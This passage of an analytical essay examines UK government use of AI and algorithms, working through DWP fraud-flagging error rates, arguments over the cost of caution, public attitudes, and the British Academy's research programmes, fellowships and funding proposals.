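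Whether a two-thirds error rate is bad depends on how many claims were wrong to begin with. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that 18 in 100 housing benefit claims were overpaid or underpaid in 2025–26, and 20 in 100 the year before. These estimates cover different years from the ones in question, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that 20 per cent of 100,000 claims are wrong, and that a tool flags 10,000 of the 100,000 and is right about 36 per cent of those it flags, the average of the three yearly figures the Guardian gives.

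| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,600 | 6,400 | 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 16,400 | 73,600 | 90,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |

If staff checked 10,000 claims at random instead, they would expect to find 2,000 wrong ones and trouble 8,000 people whose claims were correct. The tool is clearly better than chance, because it finds 1,600 more errors and troubles 1,600 fewer innocent people. It leaves 92 per cent of correct claims alone (73,600 out of 80,000). Yet most of the people it flags have done nothing wrong, because there are so many more correct claims than wrong ones that the other 8 per cent outnumber the errors it finds.

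Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The tool classifies 77.2 per cent of the 100,000 claims correctly, but a tool that flagged nobody would score 80 per cent and find none of the wrong claims. To decide whether to use the tool, officials would have to weigh the money it saves against the burden that reviews place on claimants. DWP's figures for 2021–22 show £2.71 saved for every pound spent on reviews, but they don't account for the worry and effort of proving a valid claim. An inquiry by the Information Commissioner into similar tools at 11 councils found no evidence of harm to claimants. However, DWP's guidance also let councils count a review as successful if a claimant failed to send the evidence and lost the benefit, so some of the "wrong" claims may have belonged to people who were entitled to the money.

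Shah's statistic is therefore weaker evidence against the tool than it looks. The pilot is stronger evidence. DWP introduced the tool because 64 per cent of the claims flagged in the pilot were wrong, but the rate in practice was little more than half that. Independent evaluation is meant to catch this kind of shortfall. Officials also cannot assume that targeted checks always find more errors than random ones. *DWP’s Targeted Case Review*, by CPAG, a charity that campaigns against child poverty, notes that a programme of targeted checks on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, found errors at about the same rate as random sampling.

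### The cost of waiting

Blair's side of the argument rests on the current state of public services. *Governing in the Age of AI* (Macon-Cooney, Kakkad and colleagues, 2024), a report by the Tony Blair Institute and the AI company Faculty, estimates that AI could bring productivity gains worth £40 billion a year, after costs. It argues that better use of existing tools could save lives by returning hospital bed occupancy to a safe 85 per cent, and could clear a backlog of disability benefit claims within ten months. The institute later proposed an AI assistant to direct patients to the right service, which its *Preparing the NHS for the AI era* (2025) estimates could save 29 million GP appointments a year.

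If even part of this is right, caution also harms people, such as patients who die on waiting lists. These harms are easy to overlook because they don't appear in reports on failed IT projects. Blair and Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, wrote in their foreword that "the price of inaction may be higher still". Their report also calls for the National Audit Office to change how it judges value for money so that departments can tolerate more risk of failure. Shah, who sits on that office's board, wants departments to demand much better evidence of costs and benefits.

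The £40 billion estimate assumes that government adopts AI widely and well, and Faculty has a commercial interest in that adoption. Time saved has financial value only if a department employs fewer people or gets more done. In *How to Build Progressive Public Services with Data Science and Artificial Intelligence*, Margetts, Dorobantu and Bright cite the figure and are hopeful about AI, but they acknowledge that nobody can demonstrate major productivity gains in the public sector from earlier waves of technology.

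Shah replied to the charge of delay in the New Statesman, writing that "Taking the time to do things right isn't anti-innovation". Care.data supports his point, since its managers hurried and still had no GP records after three years. But he doesn't say there how much time is enough, and if a tool works, spending a year testing it makes patients wait a year for it. He gives a better answer in his lecture, where he proposes approving low-risk tools quickly and reserving slow examination for risky ones. A trial can also start helping some patients while researchers gather the evidence.

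How much caution makes sense depends on how well AI works, and some of Shah's remarks about that are now dated. In February 2025 he told the Health Foundation audience that AI was "still a bit glitchy", and joked that it always would be, because people stop calling it AI once it works. Models have become much better since then, but evidence that they improve British public services has grown far more slowly.

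One of the better-documented cases is a machine-learning model that DWP uses to pick out suspicious requests for advance payments of Universal Credit. DWP mixes the flagged requests with a random sample and sends both to staff without telling them which are which. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* reports that on this test the model is about three times better than chance, and that requests it flags and staff then approve are delayed by a median of one day. The test is well designed because it compares the model with random selection, a comparison missing from the housing benefit figures.

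In April, Trendall (2026) reported in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years. DWP would not say whether that covered its cost. The model flagged people aged 35 and over more often, although those referrals were less likely to be right. It also flagged foreign nationals more often than British ones, but staff rejected both groups' flagged requests at the same rate. DWP has promised to retrain the model. The department also withheld information from 17 fields of its public record on the model, arguing that fraudsters could exploit it. They might, but withholding it leaves outsiders with less of the evidence O'Neill thinks they need.

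The NHS is moving ahead on a much larger scale, with a £10 billion technology programme, set out in July 2026, that includes AI for triage (deciding how urgently patients need care) and for taking notes. Global Government Forum's *UK National Health Service to use AI for faster care delivery* (2026) reports expected benefits of £41 billion over a decade. BMJ Group's *AI might help the NHS—but we need to build the evidence* notes that a new medicine would face regulatory approval, an assessment of its value and an expectation of randomised trials before widespread use. It argues that decisions about AI on this scale need similar evidence. The £41 billion is a forecast, so Shah's 2025 complaint still stands on this point.

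### Who benefits, and who speaks for the public

Even a tool that works may mostly help people who are already well off. Shah cites the Nobel laureate economist Daron Acemoglu, who argues that technology does not automatically have progressive effects. Whether machines make workers more productive or replace them depends partly on what companies and governments choose to build. Margetts and colleagues report that replacing workers with technology without enough retraining explains 50 to 70 per cent of the rise in US wage inequality between 1980 and 2016. They take up Acemoglu's idea of a "pro-human" direction for AI, which in public services would mean helping staff with tedious work instead of automating whole decisions.

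The British public is pessimistic about how the gains from AI will be shared. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports a survey of 2,000 UK adults, carried out from 16 to 29 April, and separate samples of young people, students and employers. Among the general public, 41 per cent were afraid of AI, and 24 per cent agreed that it was positive for humanity, while 39 per cent disagreed. Some 65 per cent expected its economic benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7 per cent expected society to share them fairly. Even so, 43 per cent said they would use AI, and 26 per cent said they would not.

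Shah uses the survey to argue that humanities and social science research is central to deciding whose interests AI development serves. One objection is that studying the public does not entitle scholars to speak for it, because they are unelected and can interpret the same answers differently. A minister could therefore get a different message depending on which scholar they heard. Elena Simperl, who directs King's AI institute, said of the survey that the public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI" but to do it better. Bobby Duffy, who directs King's Policy Institute, said the public's instinct was to move more carefully. Duffy's reading fits the figures better, since 66 per cent wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development.

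Shah mostly avoids the problem by writing that these disciplines can provide "deep insight from the public", which makes the scholar a source of evidence and leaves the decision to somebody accountable. But surveys can miss the people he worries about most. For a separate King's College London study in March 2026, *Use of AI in healthcare*, Focaldata polled 2,093 adults through an online panel. Someone who never uses the internet could not have taken part, so researchers would have to go and see those people to find out what they want from the NHS.

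## What the British Academy has done on AI

The first project in the British Academy's current digital programme looked at people who are cut off from digital technology. In early 2022 the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, asked the Academy to study how technology and inequality affect each other. The Academy's *Technology and inequality* sets out the office's questions, including how government could encourage people to use digital technology without deepening existing divisions.

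The Academy commissioned six research projects on digital poverty. It then published a report drawing six policy lessons from them and a shorter brief with four recommendations for government. It also held discussions with people who run services, including one for local authorities that Shah chaired. The Academy's *Technology and Inequality Roundtable Series* records that speakers there repeatedly raised the need to design digital strategies with local communities. Shah later gave public services similar advice.

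Three Academy fellows and an official from the Government Office for Science served on the group that led the study. The official's presence probably kept the work useful to ministers. It also gave the office a role in a project that the British Academy's *Digital Society* overview calls independent.

The inequality study dealt with digital technology in general. The Academy had addressed AI more directly in a partnership on AI and the future of work with UCL Public Policy, which connects researchers at University College London with policymakers. Mankoo and Digby (2024), in *What are the Possibilities of a Good Digital Society?*, date the partnership to 2021 and count it among the preparatory projects for the digital programme.

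### Thirteen papers on a good digital society

At the end of 2023 the Academy began a larger programme on what makes a good digital society, divided into four stages. "Possibilities" covers what different groups hope for and fear from technology, and "principles" covers the values behind those hopes. "Processes" are the means of putting principles into effect, and "practices" are what people and organisations then do with them. For example, a hospital might hope that AI will shorten waiting times, adopt the principle that patients can challenge a decision, set up an appeals procedure, and then check whether patients use it. Mankoo and Digby, who ran the programme's publications at the Academy, explain that the last two stages are there because principles alone are easy to misunderstand or misapply.

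For the first stage, the Academy commissioned thirteen discussion papers, which it published in 2024. Its *Call for Discussion Papers* offered £2,500 for each and invited authors to identify key issues, suggest directions or provoke debate, so the papers are better read as proposals than as findings. Their subjects range from artists' rights over AI training data to parents who track their children's phones.

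Jacob Ward's paper, as Mankoo and Digby summarise it, goes back to the 1970s, when the Post Office ran Britain's telephone network. Large financial firms lobbied for privatisation and competition to get a digital network that suited them. Ward argues that this weakened British Telecom's commitment to households and small businesses and closed off other ways of organising the network. He concludes that policymakers should talk to engineers early, because technical choices can set a policy that is hard to reverse. This is a more practical use of history than most of Shah's examples, although one case cannot show how often the pattern recurs.

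Anna Dent compares two ways of helping people who are out of work. Universal Credit uses standardised digital processes to check claimants and influence their behaviour, while some local schemes in Scotland and Liverpool build relationships with the people they serve. Dent cites evidence that relationship-based schemes improve employment, but doubts they would survive being scaled up into a national system that ties benefits to job-seeking. Rachel Coldicutt wants a new public body to gather what charities and community groups know about the effects of technology and to speak for the public interest alongside institutions such as the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI systems. This would give the public a permanent voice in government, though someone would still have to choose which groups the new body listened to.

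### Who should secure the good

The Academy asked its authors about a "good" digital society. Hale, Jones and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Do We Mean When We Talk About a Good Digital Society?* that people assume this is the goal without agreeing on what it is. They propose equity, resilience and sustainability as necessary conditions. Two other papers show how much scholars can disagree even when they share such values.

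In *The Possibilities of a ‘Public Service’ Intervention*, Helen Jay objects that British technology policy aims to promote growth and limit harm but sets no goals for what technology should do for democracy. Her model is public service broadcasting. Parliament sets the BBC's remit, a licence fee protects it from the market, and its leaders answer to Parliament. Jay would apply the same approach to search engines and social media. Government could fund public alternatives, place public service duties on the largest companies, or support algorithms that recommend reliable civic information over whatever holds people's attention.

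Jay does not think well-meaning companies can do this job, because a company that chooses a public purpose can later drop it. Her example is OpenAI, which a non-profit board controlled. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, but staff threatened to leave for Microsoft and Altman got his job back. Jay infers that the company and its shareholders got to choose between public and commercial aims, and that everyone else could only hope they chose well.

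Peter Bloom, in *Envisioning a Just and Sustainable Digital Future*, thinks the problem is more fundamental. He calls the UK's approach "Capitalist Optimism", because it trusts innovation to produce growth, and the European Union's AI Act "Capitalist Future Proofing", because it protects individuals from harm while leaving the economic system as it is. He wants communities to own and govern digital resources together. His examples include Stocksy United, a photography platform owned by its artists, and Guifi.net, a community network in Spain that provides affordable internet access to more than 35,000 people.

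Suppose a country wanted an AI assistant to answer questions about benefits and health. Under Jay's model, public money would pay for it, Parliament would give it a duty to be accurate, and MPs could question the person in charge. Under Bloom's, its users would own it and decide together how it worked and who could use their data. Jay would let the service run alongside commercial ones. Bloom thinks the problem comes from an economy run for profit and growth, so in his view an isolated public service would leave most of it unsolved.

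Jay has the better answer on accountability, since people can hold a national institution to its remit. But she acknowledges that public broadcasters have been paternalistic, that governments may try to interfere, and that the benefits of a public service approach are harder to see in technology than in television. Bloom's plan gives the state less power. Its weakness is scale, because none of his examples costs nearly as much as developing an advanced AI model, and Paolo Gerli, who also wrote for the Academy, found that cooperatives of this kind often struggle to grow. The two proposals overlap, as Jay also allows for community-run technology. They differ on how much of the existing economy to keep, which is a choice for governments to make with the help of research.

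In July 2024 the Academy brought the authors together with people from government, universities and civil society, who suggested equity, sustainability and public participation as principles for the second stage. The British Academy's *Call for evidence* then asked about the principles that governments, companies and other bodies already use, set a deadline of 31 March 2025 and promised a document mapping the results. The Academy's overview of the programme still lists that call among its latest work and announces nothing from the third stage. In 2026, about three years after it began, the programme therefore appears to be at the second of its four stages. The remaining two are the most likely to produce advice on what a department should do.

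### The AI summits

On 12 October 2023, a few weeks before the UK government's international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the British Academy and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) held a private roundtable on how AI could serve the public good. It was one of four official events before the summit, and the Academy says the results were meant to directly inform the summit's planning. After the summit, the UK's four national academies issued a joint statement that put the humanities and social sciences alongside science, engineering and medicine.

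The Academy also took part in the AI Fringe, a separate series of events that included people from outside the official meeting. On 30 October 2023 it and UCL held a public debate on AI and good work, with speakers from publishing, accountancy, law and an employment research institute. On 11 February 2025, during the Paris AI Action Summit, it organised a second panel, on how SHAPE subjects could help in "aligning AI with the public interest". This aim is broader than technical alignment, because a model can do what its developer intends and still serve the public badly.

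These events gave the Academy an audience and access to officials, but having access is far from changing a decision. Jay makes a similar point about civil society and academic work on technology, in which she includes the Fringe and the Academy's discussion papers. She considers this work vital for getting public and ethical concerns heard, but says it can often lack the "resource, scale or teeth" to bring change.

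### Researchers inside government

Innovation Fellowships are the Academy's most direct attempt to close that gap. They fund researchers in the humanities and social sciences to work with an outside organisation. On the policy-led route, the Academy chooses government partners, and a researcher spends 12 months on a problem the partner helped define. The British Academy's *Innovation Fellowships* (2025) lists seven awards on digital society, worth about £640,000 in total.

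| Fellow | Host | Subject | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophie Frost | Department for Culture, Media and Sport | Digital innovation and regional growth | £64,102 |
| Richard Osborne | Department for Culture, Media and Sport | AI, intellectual property and the creative industries | £88,821 |
| Natalie Leesakul | DSIT, AI Policy Directorate | How regulating AI affects its adoption | £106,704 |
| Jack Stilgoe | DSIT, AI Security Institute | Government's approach to AI safety | £93,866 |
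| Stergios Aidinlis | Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum | AI regulation and auditing | £72,495 |
| Yiquan Gu | Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum | AI regulation and auditing | £119,718 |
| Pieter Verdegem | Ofcom, the communications regulator | AI and public trust in information | £94,286 |

The Academy ran this round with BRAID (Bridging Responsible AI Divides), a programme that links researchers with organisations trying to use AI responsibly. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Alex Taylor receives BRAID fellowship*, BRAID has £15.9 million over six years from UKRI's Arts and Humanities Research Council. Edinburgh leads BRAID with the BBC and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which Shah helped to found. BRAID has 17 fellows of its own, in companies, charities, public bodies and cultural institutions, and the Academy's fellows can join their activities.

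Stilgoe, a professor of science and technology policy at UCL, had chaired the Academy's 2023 Fringe debate. At the AI Security Institute, he was to work alongside its engineers and policymakers on topics that might include tracking the development of AI, evaluating its risks to national security and public welfare, and finding ways to make society more resilient to them. He does not appear to have published any results from the fellowship. Advice given inside a security body may never become public, so the lack of publications is weak evidence about the fellowship's value, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge what his discipline added.

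Leesakul's brief was to examine whether some kinds of regulation increase AI adoption by making people trust AI more and making the rules clearer. This question is central to Shah's dispute with those who want AI adopted faster. If they do, Shah would have better evidence than the story of care.data alone for his claim that listening to the public does not slow innovation.

Because the hosts help to write the briefs, they are more likely to use the answers, but a fellow has less freedom to tell a department that it is asking the wrong question. Shah values these subjects partly because they ask in whose interests people develop technology, and a fellow working to a regulator's priorities may have little chance to ask that. The priorities also change. The British Academy's *Innovation Fellowships 26 27 Scope Summary Digital Society* names only two partners for the 2026–27 round, the Digital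 Regulation Cooperation Forum and the Department for Work and Pensions, and does not include the AI Security Institute.

### From advice to decisions

The British Academy's fellowships on training are the clearest sign of its influence. Its *Two Innovation Fellowships awarded to support research into AI Skills* (2025) announced more than £180,000 for two researchers to work with the Department for Education. One policy-led fellow, Nisreen Ameen of Royal Holloway, University of London, worked with Skills England, the government body responsible for identifying and meeting training needs.

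In *AI skills for the UK workforce*, Ameen (2025) studied ten sectors of the economy using six workshops, a policy roundtable and existing research. She identified six barriers to training, including the cost for small firms and courses that are slow to catch up with new tools. Employers, teachers and learners also use the term "AI skills" to mean different things, and some workers lack the basic digital skills they would need first. She also produced a framework of skills for different levels of job, a nine-stage model of how organisations adopt AI, and a checklist for employers.

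Skills England published the report in October 2025. Skills England's *Help for UK businesses to fill £400bn AI skills gap* says the agency will use the report to help develop a government scheme with technology companies to give 7.5 million workers AI skills by 2030. This is a specific government commitment to use research that the Academy funded, and it concerns the adoption of AI, where Shah says the humanities and social sciences have most to offer.

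The influence is still modest. Ministers had already decided to train the 7.5 million, so Ameen's work could affect how the scheme operated but not whether it existed. Skills England's endorsement is less independent because the agency was a partner in the research, and the report carries a notice that the opinions in it are not necessarily the agency's. The £400 billion in the headline estimates what AI adoption could add to the economy by 2030, not what her tools would achieve. Her workshops could show what employers and trainers find difficult, but not whether the tools improve anyone's skills.

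The collaboration continued in June with *What Works for AI Upskilling in the UK* (Ameen, 2026). Skills England's *Research evidence analysis and methodology* sets out Ameen's six principles, which include making training practical and accessible. AI training is also one of the two digital subjects in the 2026–27 fellowships, according to the University of Oxford's *British Academy Innovation Fellowships 2026-2027*.

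The Academy has done much other work on AI, but with little visible effect on policy. Its accounts of the inequality study, the discussion papers and the summit events mention no government decision that followed from them, although it would have good reason to report one. Officials may have used some of the advice without citing it. The British Academy's *Autumn budget 2026* (2026), a submission to the Treasury, says that philosophical research at Oxford has helped shape international approaches to AI governance and safety. If so, that supports the case for philosophy, but it is not a result of the Academy's own AI projects.

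### A reserved share of AI funding

In his UKRI essay, Shah welcomed UKRI's strategy for 2026 to 2031 for indicating the value of the humanities and social sciences. He asked UKRI to frame its calls for research on government and industrial priorities so that every discipline can contribute. He also wanted "other funders of AI" to reserve a proportion of their money for "the human questions", but did not say which funders he meant or how large the proportion should be.

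The Academy's Budget submission is close to the first request. In it, the Academy asks the government to protect the £22.6 billion awarded for research and development, strengthen investment in discovery-led research across all disciplines, and recognise what SHAPE subjects contribute to national priorities. None of the five main recommendations is to reserve a share of AI funding, so that idea seems to be Shah's own.

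The case for opening calls to every discipline is strong. If a funder asks only for better diagnostic software, nobody will apply to study why hospitals fail to use the software they have. Changing the wording takes little effort, and reviewers can still reject a poor proposal. A reserved share is harder to justify because it protects some applicants from competition. It might be necessary if reviewers with technical backgrounds routinely mark down other kinds of research, but Shah offered no evidence that they do. It could also lead funders to support weak projects when there are too few good ones.

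Even a small share of AI funding could pay for a lot of this research. The seven digital fellowships cost an average of about £91,000 each, so 5 per cent of a hypothetical £100 million AI programme would fund roughly 55 of them. Whether 55 would be worthwhile depends on the results of the first seven, most of which are not yet public.

The Academy stands to gain from both requests. It distributed more than £37 million for discovery research in 2025–26, and its fellows and award-holders work in the subjects that would receive the money. This interest does not make Shah wrong, and engineers who ask for more computing power have interests too. But it is a reason for funders to set the size of any reserved share themselves and to define it by the question under study. The research on teams of AI agents by Srinivasan and colleagues would then qualify, whichever department it came from, because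 it used social psychology to explain a failure in AI systems. A share defined by discipline would benefit the Academy's members more reliably, but might exclude the kind of work Shah says he wants.
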